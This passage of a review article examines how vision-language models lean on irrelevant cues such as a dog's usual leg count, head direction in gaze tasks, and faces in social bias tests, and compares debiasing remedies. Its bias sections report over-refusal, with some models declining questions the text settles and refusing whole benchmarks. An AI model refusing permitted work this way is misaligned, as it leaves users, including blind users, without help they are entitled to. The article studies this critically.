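"Background" has a broad meaning here. The researchers sometimes made flags, boards and other drawn images look substantially different from the originals, so part of the gain may come from models no longer recognising the subject. By contrast, printing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

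The rest of a picture can create an expectation about one part of it, as well as trigger one learned in training. The study also used newly invented grids in which one cell broke the pattern, and 43% of the answers gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested.

The Audi example showed that attending to the right evidence isn't enough to answer correctly. To find out whether the right count was available inside a model, researchers trained simple classifiers on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The classifiers could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95.3% of the time using the image encoder's output, and 89.1% of the time using the last layer of the language model. The model itself was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" almost every time.

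So the information can be present all the way through a model without determining its answer. Attention can bring in the evidence for a fifth leg, but the output also depends on how strongly the model is biased toward answering four. These results call for caution because the method for making five-legged animals adds the leg in a separate editing step, so the classifiers may have partly learned to detect traces of editing. The language model also had only half a billion parameters and could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time.

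Models that mark each object before counting do much better. Molmo-72B, which can mark objects by outputting their coordinates, counted legs correctly in 49% of cases overall and in 90% of the cases where it marked them. The model itself selected those cases, so they may have been easier pictures.

GPT-5 did better than the original five models, with 30.7% overall and 85% on chess pieces, but still gave the familiar answer 57% of the time. Larger models aren't necessarily less prone to this. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

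### The head and the eyes

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell where someone is looking in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They showed models 1,360 photographs of a man at a table with two to four objects and asked which object he was looking at. In some photographs he turned his head naturally, and in others he pointed his head and eyes at the same object. In the most informative ones, he moved only his eyes, so any change in the answer had to come from the eyes.

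The table gives accuracy for the photographs with natural head positions. The human accuracy figures come from 59 people who saw similar photographs in a pilot.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

All five general-purpose models in the main study did worse when the objects were closer together, so they were using the picture to some extent. They did better when the man's head and eyes pointed at the same object, and often kept the same answer when only his eyes moved. When his head and eyes pointed at different objects and there were at least three objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at. Neither showed any detectable response to his eyes. GPT-4o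 and an older model, InternLM, responded to his eyes but gave more weight to his head. The claim that models use the head and ignore the eyes is therefore accurate for two of the five models.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The models are good at finding the named objects, and explaining how to do the task made almost no difference. Low resolution can't be the only cause, because people saw pictures of the same size, and sharper versions didn't help GPT-5.2. Reliance on the head can't be the only cause either, because the models were still less precise than people when the head alone gave the right answer. They must also have been poor at judging which way the head was facing.

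The researchers suspect the training data is the cause, since few pictures show eyes clearly and even fewer show them pointing away from where the head faces. To test this, they fine-tuned GazeLLE, which is not a vision-language model but a specialist model that predicts where people look. Its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 34.2% on new photographs in which the head and eyes pointed in different directions, and from 65.2% to 76.8% with natural head positions.

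Examples of the right kind evidently help. But GazeLLE got about 98% of its training photographs right, so most of what it learned about conflicting heads and eyes didn't carry over to new photographs, even ones from the same sessions. The main study also used only one man, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would help GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-VL.

### One habit or several?

All three studies involve cues that are usually reliable. The largest thing in a photograph is often its subject, dogs have four legs, and people mostly face what they are looking at. Training on ordinary pictures would reward a model for using any of these cues, and the errors show up when researchers test it on pictures where the cue is misleading.

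There is a correct answer to how many legs a five-legged dog has or which object a man at a table is looking at, but a description can differ from most people's without being wrong. The evidence about where the failures arise also differs. The correct leg count was still available in the last layer of a model that answered incorrectly, while the gaze study doesn't show whether information about eye direction gets past the image encoder. The gaze error could also be another effect of size, because a head covers far more patches than a pair of eyes.

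Of the three, the leg count seems most similar to a model picking a White man as the higher earner. In both, the model may recognise a type and give the answer that usually goes with it. If one habit caused both, the models that most often give the familiar count should also show the strongest preferences between faces. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 took both tests. Gemini gave the familiar count 77% of the time and GPT-5 57%, but their polarisation scores for income were almost the same. Two models are too few to settle the question, but the results hint that a model that gets better at noticing a fifth leg doesn't become much less likely to judge people by their faces.

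## What should a model say when the picture cannot settle the question?

When a picture can't settle a question about a person, the most useful answer describes what the picture shows and says that it doesn't show the rest. Many bias tests don't allow that answer, because the model has to choose between two people when asked who is more honest or whom to hire. When tests also offer "cannot tell" as an option, some models almost always guess, while others keep declining to answer even after a text has supplied the answer.

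### What a forced choice measures

A forced choice measures which way a model leans when it has to pick someone. It doesn't measure how often the model would pick anyone if it could decline. For VIGNETTE, Raj and colleagues used software that limits the output to the listed options. Software of this kind gives every other continuation a probability of zero and rescales the rest, so for two people A and B

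$$p_{\text{forced}}(A)=\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

Suppose that one model, when allowed to decline, does so 95% of the time, names the man 4% of the time and the woman 1% of the time. Suppose that a second model never declines and names the man 80% of the time. Both score 80% under a forced choice, although users of the first model would rarely see it pick anyone. The formula also assumes that the prompt stays the same. A prompt that lists only two people may change the probabilities, because it suggests that one of them must be right.

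The best argument for forcing a choice is that refusals can hide a bias that still affects other answers. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) drew 300 prompts from each of four earlier bias tests. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100%. Three open models refused 35 to 94%. The answers that remain may not be typical. Refusals caused the same problem in the paired task of *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*.

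Hirota and colleagues tested for bias without forcing models to guess. They attached a face to the prompt as the user's own photo and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, but the stories included more mechanics when the photo showed a man and more nurses when it showed a woman. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100, the gender score for stories was 14.5 for GPT-5, 21.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between 21 and 48 for 16 open models. A model that refuses to guess a stranger's job can therefore still associate jobs with gender.

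The race scores are harder to interpret. Every model scores between 17 and 28, and part of each score may be due to chance, because rare jobs would divide unevenly among seven groups even if a model ignored the photo. The method also tests how a model treats its user, which may differ from how it judges two strangers.

The argument against forced choice is that it can count a model as biased for an answer it would never give if it weren't forced to choose. A response that Hirota and colleagues record as a refusal can also be the right one. One of their four tests, SB-Bench, is an earlier version of a benchmark in which declining is the correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 100% of the time on SB-Bench, which makes the test useless for comparing groups, but those refusals would earn a perfect score if declining counted as correct.

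### Asking each question twice

The text benchmark *BBQ* (2021), by Parrish, Chen and colleagues, asks each question in two versions. The ambiguous version is a short story that mentions two people without giving enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that supplies the answer. A model therefore cannot do well on both by always guessing or always declining to answer.

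The researchers wrote each template by hand around a documented stereotype and filled in different groups to produce 58,492 examples. Each template has two opposite questions. In one example, a man and a woman visit a counsellor, and the questions are who wants to give up science and who wants to major in physics. A model that tends to choose the man regardless of the question will name him both times, while a model that follows the stereotype will name the woman for the first question and the man for the second.

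BBQ's original bias score counts only the answers that name someone:

$$s=2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1,\qquad s_{\text{amb}}=(1-\text{accuracy})\,s$$

If a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 8 of the other 10, $s$ is 0.6 and $s_{\text{amb}}$ is 0.06. The second figure is low because the model rarely guesses, even though its guesses lean heavily one way. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text models answered "unknown" to nearly all ambiguous questions, which left too few other answers to compare groups with confidence.

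### How often do models guess from looks?

Chen, Cai and colleagues, in *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, built MultiBBQ, a version of BBQ with generated pictures, and tested 28 models on it. The answer options are "the person on the left", "the person on the right" and "unknown". In one condition the model sees only a picture and a question. In another it also reads a text that settles the answer. The table gives percentages for eight of the models. The last column covers only the questions where the text contradicts the stereotype.

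| Model | Picture only: "unknown" | Picture only: stereotyped guess | Text settles it: correct | Text contradicts stereotype: stereotyped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.2 | 6.7 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.8 | 5.8 | 85.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.1 | 10.1 | 91.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.7 | 15.4 | 92.3 | 4.3 |
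| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.7 | 23.3 | 94.2 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 6.0 | 51.6 | 80.9 | 19.5 |

LLaVA-1.6-13B guessed 94% of the time, but only about 55% of its guesses were stereotyped. InternVL3.5-38B guessed 35% of the time, and two thirds of its guesses were stereotyped. A model can thus be bad at declining to answer without relying heavily on stereotypes, so a useful test has to report both how often a model guesses and how often its guesses are stereotyped.

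Pictures seem to make models less cautious than words do. In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) turned 12,640 ambiguous BBQ questions into pictures and tested 23 open models on both versions. All 23 answered "unknown" less often with pictures, by 29 percentage points on average. The rate fell from 95% to 85% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 91% to 38% for InternVL3.5-38B. When models guessed from a picture, they gave the stereotyped answer 72.5% of the time on questions where the researchers had labelled one. These labels cover only 27% of the race questions and none of the questions about wealth.

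Misreading the pictures doesn't explain the drop. When seven of the models were asked to pick, for example, which person looked wealthier or was older, each was right more than 90% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 92.6% of these questions right but chose "unknown" for only 8% of the bias questions.

The two versions differ in more than the medium, though. The text version names the groups in the options, while the picture version offers only left and right. Words such as "Muslim" may help a model recognize a question about bias. Adding the group names to the options beside the picture would test this. BBQ's text has also been public since 2021, so models may have seen it in training and learned that "unknown" is often correct. The picture version also drops the story, but restoring a neutral description of the scene recovered fewer than five of the 29 points.

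Real photographs give a similar result. *BBQ-V* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) paired BBQ's ambiguous questions with photographs from the web and let 19 models answer in their own words. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers for qualities such as fairness and reliance on stereotypes. Overall scores ran from 43% for Llama-3.2-11B to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though they don't measure how often a model guessed. When four of the models received the question without the photo, their scores rose by 15 to 19 points.

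The researchers blurred the faces for privacy, so the models were responding mainly to clothes, hair, build, visible skin and the setting. When asked which of two people leaving an office was the secretary, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave as its reasons that secretaries are often female and that the woman was wearing a blue top and black skirt.

Models also scored lower when they wrote freely than when they answered multiple-choice questions. InternVL3-8B scored 58% in its own words and 73% when "cannot be determined" was one of three options. Narnaware and colleagues suggest that models sometimes pick the safe option arbitrarily. Listing that option may also prompt models to decline. Either way, a good score on a three-option test probably overstates how cautious a model will be in ordinary conversation, where nobody offers it the option.

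### How often do models override the text?

In MultiBBQ, some models gave the stereotyped answer even though the text contradicted it (9% of cases for GPT-5 and 20% for LLaVA-1.6-13B). Some of these errors may come from confusing left and right, as in VIGNETTE, rather than from letting looks outweigh the text. The text refers to "the woman", but the options offer only left and right.

The GPT models' bigger problem was declining to answer. GPT-5 correctly answered only 38% of the questions that the text settled. Chen and colleagues call this over-refusal and treat it as a failure to reason from the evidence.

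A better explanation may be that developers have trained some models not to judge race by sight, which a model must do to match "the White man" in a text to a person in a picture. The results by group support this. The published scores combine the ambiguous and settled questions, but we can estimate the settled scores by assuming that GPT-4o answered "unknown" to about 99% of the ambiguous questions in every group, as it did overall. On that assumption, it got only about 10% of the settled questions right for race and 11% for religion, compared with roughly 45% for gender and 50% for age. Much of the apparent failure to use the text may therefore be a refusal to say which person is Black or Muslim. Calling the people "the person on the left" and "the person on the right" in the text would separate the two explanations. Narnaware and colleagues did this in their own version, where GPT-4o-mini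 scored 75% when the text contained the answer, close to the other five models they tested.

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reran MultiBBQ in November on 1,640 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same picture and question, but only one includes the text that settles the answer. Three of the five models it tested are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing prose. The table gives percentages.

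| Model | Evidence missing: guessed | Text settles it: "unknown" | Text settles it: wrong person | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 87.8 |
| JEV-27B-VL | 12.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| d3-27B | 15.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 84.5 |

When the text gives the answer, all five models now rarely override it, naming the wrong person in fewer than 4% of cases. Guessing is still common when the evidence is missing. Gemma 4 guessed far less often than Gemma 3 did in the original study, but it also declined to answer more than 10% of the questions it could have answered. Qwen3.8-27B guessed slightly more often than Qwen2.5-VL-32B had, although the two studies read the models' answers differently.

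Whether the models declined to answer also depended on the format of the answer options. When the researchers presented the options as an image and left the question as text, the share of unsupported answers rose by more than 25 percentage points for both Qwen3.8-27B and Jev 1.14. An audit that uses only typed options could miss this increase.

### How developers handle such questions

OpenAI used the term "ungrounded inference" for a conclusion that nothing in the image or the text justifies. The term appears in the 2023 system card, or safety report, for GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images. Early versions of the model drew such conclusions about people in photographs, so OpenAI had the model refuse requests that called for them. It called this approach conservative and hoped that later models could answer questions about people where the risk was low.

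According to the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI trained the model's voice mode to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, because a voice can't reveal it, but to give a hedged answer about an accent, which a listener can hear. On OpenAI's test of this behaviour, the share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. The same distinction suits pictures, where a model can describe a smile or an apron but decline to rate the person's honesty.

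The bias chapter of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists a single test, on first-person fairness, which measures whether a model treats its users differently depending on who they seem to be. This is closer to the experiment with the user's own photo than to a question about a stranger. Several of Anthropic's system cards report results on the text version of BBQ. Since models tend to be less cautious with pictures, a good score on the text version doesn't guarantee good behaviour with a photograph.

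### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and some police work. Its list omits most of the traits that bias tests cover, including gender, age, honesty and competence. It is less clear how far the ban applies to a general chatbot that answers one question about one photo.

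A second ban, in force since the same date, covers systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore may not use a model to read applicants' or employees' moods from their faces, even if the model is accurate. Outside those settings, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, so it is legal but subject to extra duties.

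The Act also classes hiring systems as high-risk. It allows employers to use models that filter applications or evaluate candidates, but the provider must manage risks, examine the data for bias and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the start date depends on the outcome of that proposal.

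### The cost of declining

*CSR-Bench* (2026) takes the strict view that a model should refuse to make a social judgement when the only evidence is how someone looks. Its questions cover judgements such as suitability for a job, based on gender, age, race, clothing, facial expression or details such as tattoos. A hedged guess can still influence an employer, which is a good reason to be strict about such questions.

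A model that applied the same rule to every question about a person, however, would withhold ordinary help. Blind people who tried GPT-4V through Be My Eyes, an app that describes their surroundings, wanted to know what the people they met looked like and what they looked like in photographs themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4V system card that sighted people get this information just by looking. A blind user who asks whether a colleague is smiling, or roughly how old a stranger at the door is, has a legitimate reason to ask, and the picture contains relevant evidence.

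Even race and religion are complicated. A user may want to know whether a photograph for a brochure shows a varied group of people, or what someone is wearing on his head. A model can describe skin tone and a turban without stating the person's ancestry or beliefs. The user can still draw a conclusion from the description, and it may be wrong, but a sighted user could make the same mistake looking at the photograph.

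For VIGNETTE's two cooks, a good answer to "Who should I hire as a chef?" would be that both people are cooking, that the picture doesn't show who cooks better, and that their experience or a trial shift would help decide. The current tests would count this as correct but give no credit for the description. Each BBQ pair could have a third question that the picture does answer, such as who is holding a knife. This would expose a model that scores well on ambiguous questions only because it won't talk about people.

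## What reduces reliance on irrelevant cues?

Leaving out a person's photo is the only sure way to stop a model from responding to it, but this works only when the question can be answered without the photo. Other methods hide part of the picture, tell the model what to ignore, change its computation or retrain it. These usually reduce the effect of irrelevant cues without eliminating it, and some make the model worse at the task.

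After a good remedy, a model's answer should no longer change when only the face changes, but it should still change when the relevant evidence does. Without the second requirement, a model that always picks the person on the left would pass. The model should also stay about as accurate on other tasks.

### Changing the picture

An employer with typed résumés loses almost nothing by leaving out the photos, because a headshot contains no evidence about qualifications. Leaving them out removes only one source of bias, since names and addresses can still reveal gender or race. But a model needs the picture to answer a question such as which of two cooks is holding the knife.

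Blurring the face is a compromise. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps when a model has to work out where a photograph was taken, a task to which people are irrelevant. They used an image editor to insert people from seven racial groups into 329 photographs with known locations. Their most detailed results are for GeoCLIP, a specialist model that matches pictures to coordinates and doesn't answer in text. The table shows how often GeoCLIP's guess was within 2,500 km of the right place.

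| What GeoCLIP saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 81.9% |
| Person inserted | 55.3% |
| Person inserted, face blurred | 63.7% |
| Person inserted, then covered in black | 72.7% |
| Original photograph, same area covered in black | 73.4% |

Blurring the face recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and covering the whole person recovered about two thirds. Most of the remaining loss came from hiding part of the scene. The last two rows are almost equal, so accidental changes to the rest of the picture had little effect on accuracy.

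The blur left clothes, hair and build visible, which may explain why it didn't help more. But the researchers inserted only people, and a parked car in the foreground might also lower accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from how the person looks. Blurring also helped more for Latino people (11.7 points) than for White people (1.7 points).

Masking is riskier when the question is about the person. Covering a cook hides the face, but also the hands and knife that show what the cook is doing. Removing the background helped models count the legs of altered animals, but in a photo of someone crying, it would remove the wedding or funeral that explains the tears. Whoever decides what to hide therefore needs to know the question first.

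A mask can also reduce bias without improving accuracy. *CounterCount* (2026) tests whether models' counts reflect what a picture shows or prior expectations. Heavier blurring slightly reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's bias but didn't make its answers more accurate.

### Changing the instruction

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model which cue to use. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested how well this works on 1,200 pictures whose shape and texture disagree. One might have the outline of a cat and the texture of an elephant's skin. The model picks from 16 kinds of object, and its shape bias is

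$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match each cue. If a model names the cat 45 times, the elephant 30 times and something else 25 times, its shape bias is 60%.

People have a shape bias of 96%, meaning that 96% of their decisions follow shape rather than texture, while a standard image classifier has one of 22%. With a neutral question, the vision-language models scored between 53% and 74%. Asking for the shape usually changed the bias little, and asking for the texture had more effect. The researchers then had a language model write and refine prompts to push the bias as far as possible in each direction. The best prompts moved it only between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy.

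People are also hard to steer this way. In an earlier experiment, people told to ignore the shape still followed it about 70% of the time. Using a larger language model didn't make the vision-language models easier to steer. Other prompts might work better, although the search already had an advantage because it optimised prompts on the same pictures used for the final scores.

Gavrikov and colleagues excluded social biases, so their results don't show whether "ignore the face" would work. The closest evidence comes from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), which used 5,000 photographs of people. The researchers asked models whether each person had a certain trait or skill, or was suited to a certain job, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as options. They counted a trait as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between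 men and women.

Adding an instruction not to judge people by their physical characteristics reduced the share of biased personality traits from 86% to 80%, averaged over five models. For occupations, the share fell from 56% to 41%. The average score on MMBench, a broad test of questions about pictures, also fell, from 60% to 53%, although the researchers say the instruction hardly affected general performance. In percentage terms, the loss was smaller on two of three other tests and about the same on the third.

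A prompt can also reduce measured bias by making the model give wrong answers about everyone. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies on generated pictures of people at work. Each picture has a second version that changes the person's gender. The model chooses between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary, and the paper measures bias as the difference in the model's probabilities between the two versions.

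Asking three models to remove the bias from their first answer made the bias worse in two. Asking them to explain possible biases before answering reduced it in all three, by 12 to 53%. But in one example where the right answer was "legal secretary", the probability of that answer fell from 94% to 16% for one version of the picture and from 77% to 6% for the other. The gap between the versions shrank from 16 points to 10, mainly because the model had almost stopped choosing the right answer.

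Instructions seem more useful when the picture contains a clear answer. In *CounterCount*, an instruction improved models' counts on altered pictures but had little effect on ordinary ones. In the word-rating study, telling a model to judge only the word also reduced some of its errors.

### Examples in the prompt

Worked examples can influence a model much more than an instruction can, but that influence may not be helpful. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models up to eight example pictures with captions or answers before the real question. Some sets of examples showed only men, some showed only women, and some showed equal numbers of each.

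In one task, the model had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her", according to the picture. Without examples, the MiniCPM model's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. Eight examples showing only women reversed the bias, making the error rate 27.2 points higher for men. In a version with two people in each picture, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight male examples and for 9.7% after eight female ones. Irrelevant examples can therefore override clear evidence in the picture.

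The same effect was much smaller in captions, usually a point or two. Phi-3.5's gap in captions was smaller with eight balanced examples than with eight examples of one gender, but it was smallest with no examples.

Xiang and colleagues found no such effect on question answering and concluded that the gender of the examples matters only when the answer uses gendered words. But they tested question answering on only three models, using questions that have a correct answer. Eight examples of male chefs might still affect an answer to "Whom should I hire?", even if the only options are "left" and "right".

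Replacing the photographs in the examples with generated pictures reduced the gender gap in captions for most of the models. The reduction was usually less than half a percentage point, and the largest was 0.9 points.

### Changing the computation

Researchers can change how a model uses the picture instead of relying on the prompt. Kang and colleagues found that attention sinks, parts of the picture that draw high attention whatever the question is, contributed little to LLaVA's answers. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, moves some of that attention to the rest of the picture.

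The first step is to choose the attention heads that seem to respond to the picture's content. The method skips heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention. For each remaining head, it calculates the share of the attention on the image that goes to tokens other than sinks:

$$r_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in V\setminus S}\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that text token $i$ gives to token $j$, $V$ is the set of visual tokens, and $S$ is the set of sinks in the image and the text. For general tasks, the method keeps heads with $r_i$ of at least 0.8.

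In the second step, each sink in those heads gives up a fraction $p$ of its attention, which the researchers set to 0.6. The other visual tokens share this budget, $\Omega$, in proportion to the attention they already had:

$$\Omega_i=p\sum_{k\in S}\alpha_{ik},\qquad \alpha'_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}+\Omega_i\,\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in V\setminus S}\alpha_{ik}}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.40 of its attention to a sink in the text, 0.05 to a sink on the kitchen wall, 0.30 to the pan, 0.15 to the cook's face and 0.10 to ordinary words. Then $r_i$ is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, so the method keeps this head. The two sinks lose 0.27 in total, which raises the pan's weight to 0.48 and the face's to 0.24. The weights still sum to 1.

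The gains were modest. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, a test about objects and their relations, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 64.5% to 64.7%. It was essential to redistribute attention only in selected heads. When the researchers did so in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its scores on three benchmarks fell to zero because it could no longer produce answers.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on general tasks, not on judgements of people, and the formula gives little reason to expect it to make those judgements fairer. It multiplies the weights of the pan and the face by the same factor, 1.6 in the example, so the ratio between them stays the same. It also increases the weight of the picture relative to the text, which could make judgements of a résumé with a photo attached less fair.

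Other methods try to remove information about a person's group from inside the model. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (2024) shifts the model's internal vectors for the picture away from protected attributes. Models from the LLaVA and Llama 3 families then mentioned those attributes less often, without losing accuracy. But a model that no longer mentions that a person is a woman may still be less likely to recommend hiring her. When Xiao and colleagues removed a gender direction from the visual vectors, bias in the models' choice of occupation fell by less than a point in all three models.

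It is also hard to target one attribute alone. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) identifies units that respond to gender, age or race and deactivates them. Deactivating the race units reduced a measure of gender imbalance by 7.9%, almost as much as the 8.0% reduction from deactivating the gender units.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (CED), keeps gender information but balances its effect. They train simple classifiers to tell men from women using the vectors inside the model's vision component, which gives a gender direction at each layer. When the picture shows a man, CED shifts the picture's vectors along those directions to imitate the same scene with a woman. It then runs the language model on both versions, finds the layer where their predictions differ most, and combines the predictions from that layer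 to choose the next token.

For example, a model might give "surgeon" a probability of 88% with the man's picture and 73% with the shifted version (log-odds of 2 and 1). Averaging the log-odds gives 1.5, or 82%. If the shift worked perfectly, a picture of a woman in the same scene would produce the same two predictions and the same 82%. In practice, the shift is imperfect and the weights vary from token to token, so some of the gap remains.

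The table gives my averages of the results for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2. Lower is better for bias.

| Method | Gender bias | Correct occupation | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| Ask the model to remove bias | 19.0 | 73.7 | 76.4 |
| Ask it to explain biases first | 11.7 | 69.2 | 67.6 |
| Remove a gender direction | 18.0 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| Suppress deliberately biased answers | 17.2 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
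| CED | 7.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |

CED did best by a wide margin, though the comparison slightly favours it because the researchers tuned the strength of its shift on a tenth of each benchmark but ran the other methods with their original settings. CED also takes more computation, since it needs another version of the picture for each additional group.

### Changing the training

An older approach was to train a classifier to use the right part of a picture. In 2022 work on landbirds and waterbirds, Petryk and colleagues used an existing vision-language model to find the region that matched a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", then trained the classifier to rely on that region instead of the background. This suits a bird on the wrong background but is less useful for two cooks, because the region that matches "a person" includes the face.

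Another option is to train a model to be neutral about people directly. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* also tested this, using the loss

$$L=|p(\text{yes})-0.5|+|p(\text{no})-0.5|$$

which is zero only when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, leaving nothing for "unsure". Training all the parameters of the language model reduced the share of biased occupations from 56% to 29%, but the MMBench score fell from 60% to 45%. Training a small set of added parameters reduced the share to 38%, with a score of 54%. The researchers consider these the best compromises among the methods they tested.

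The target is questionable because the right answer is "unsure" when a photograph contains no evidence about someone's skills, but this loss rewards equal odds of "yes" and "no". The researchers had also removed photographs that revealed a job, so the bias test can't show whether the retrained models would still take a chef's jacket into account.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, trained models on counterfactual pictures, which show different groups in the same roles. They found that a balanced training set wasn't enough and gave more weight to the people a model tends to overlook. Their measure, skew, compares a group's share of the people whom the model labels as, say, nurses with its share of the actual nurses:

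$$\mathrm{Skew}=\ln\frac{\text{share among people labelled as nurses}}{\text{share among actual nurses}}$$

If half of the nurses are men but only 10% of the people labelled as nurses are men, the skew for men is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The method multiplies each picture's training loss by $e^{-\mathrm{Skew}}$, so a picture of a male nurse counts five times as much as usual and one of a female nurse about 0.56 times as much. It also presents overlooked cases to the model more often.

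Cheng and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on pictures of occupations and tested it on three datasets. The table shows the typical share that the most overlooked group received, as a percentage of its fair share, calculated from their skew scores.

| Test pictures | Before | Ordinary training | With extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, as in training | 13% | 76% | 84% |
| Faces from another dataset | 6% | 17% | 42% |
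| Other concepts, such as education | 20% | 20% | 22% |

The improvement hardly carried over to other concepts in LLaVA-7B, but in Qwen-VL-7B the same figure rose from 22% to 49%. General accuracy barely changed, and LLaVA-7B's MMBench score fell from 64.7% to 64.2%.

Skew doesn't measure whether the labels are right, so a model that assigned occupations at random would get a perfect score. The faces also come without any occupation labels. Spreading the guesses more evenly between groups is an improvement, but declining to guess would often be better.

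Developers could also hide faces during training. *Privacy Blur* (2025) reports that training an image-and-text model on pictures with obscured faces had a negligible effect on accuracy. The tests involved classifying things such as objects and traffic signs, so accuracy could fall much more when a model has to read expressions.

### Which remedies pass all three tests?

Most studies leave at least one of the three tests out, as the table shows.

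| Remedy | Less affected by gender or race? | Still uses relevant evidence? | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the face | Partly | Yes, for locations | Not tested |
| Fairness instruction | Slightly | Not tested | Down 7 points on MMBench |
| Visual Attention Redistribution | Not tested | Not tested for people | Slightly up |
| Training for equal "yes" and "no" | Partly | Not tested | Down 6 to 15 points on MMBench |
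| Counterfactual training | Mostly for occupations | Not tested | About the same |
| CED | Yes, by about 60% | Yes, for occupations | Down 1 point on MMBench |

Only Xiao and colleagues compared methods on something close to all three tests, and only CED did well on each. Their version of the first test is too loose, because a generated picture of a woman can differ from the man's picture in more than the face. The pairs in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* would be stricter. Their version of the second test is indirect. Choosing the right occupation requires relevant evidence, but they didn't keep the person the same and change only the tools or the setting.

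CED also needs access to a model's internal vectors, which companies don't normally give to people who use their models through a website. Those users can leave out the photo, hide part of it or change the prompt, but only leaving out the photo reliably stops it from affecting the answer.
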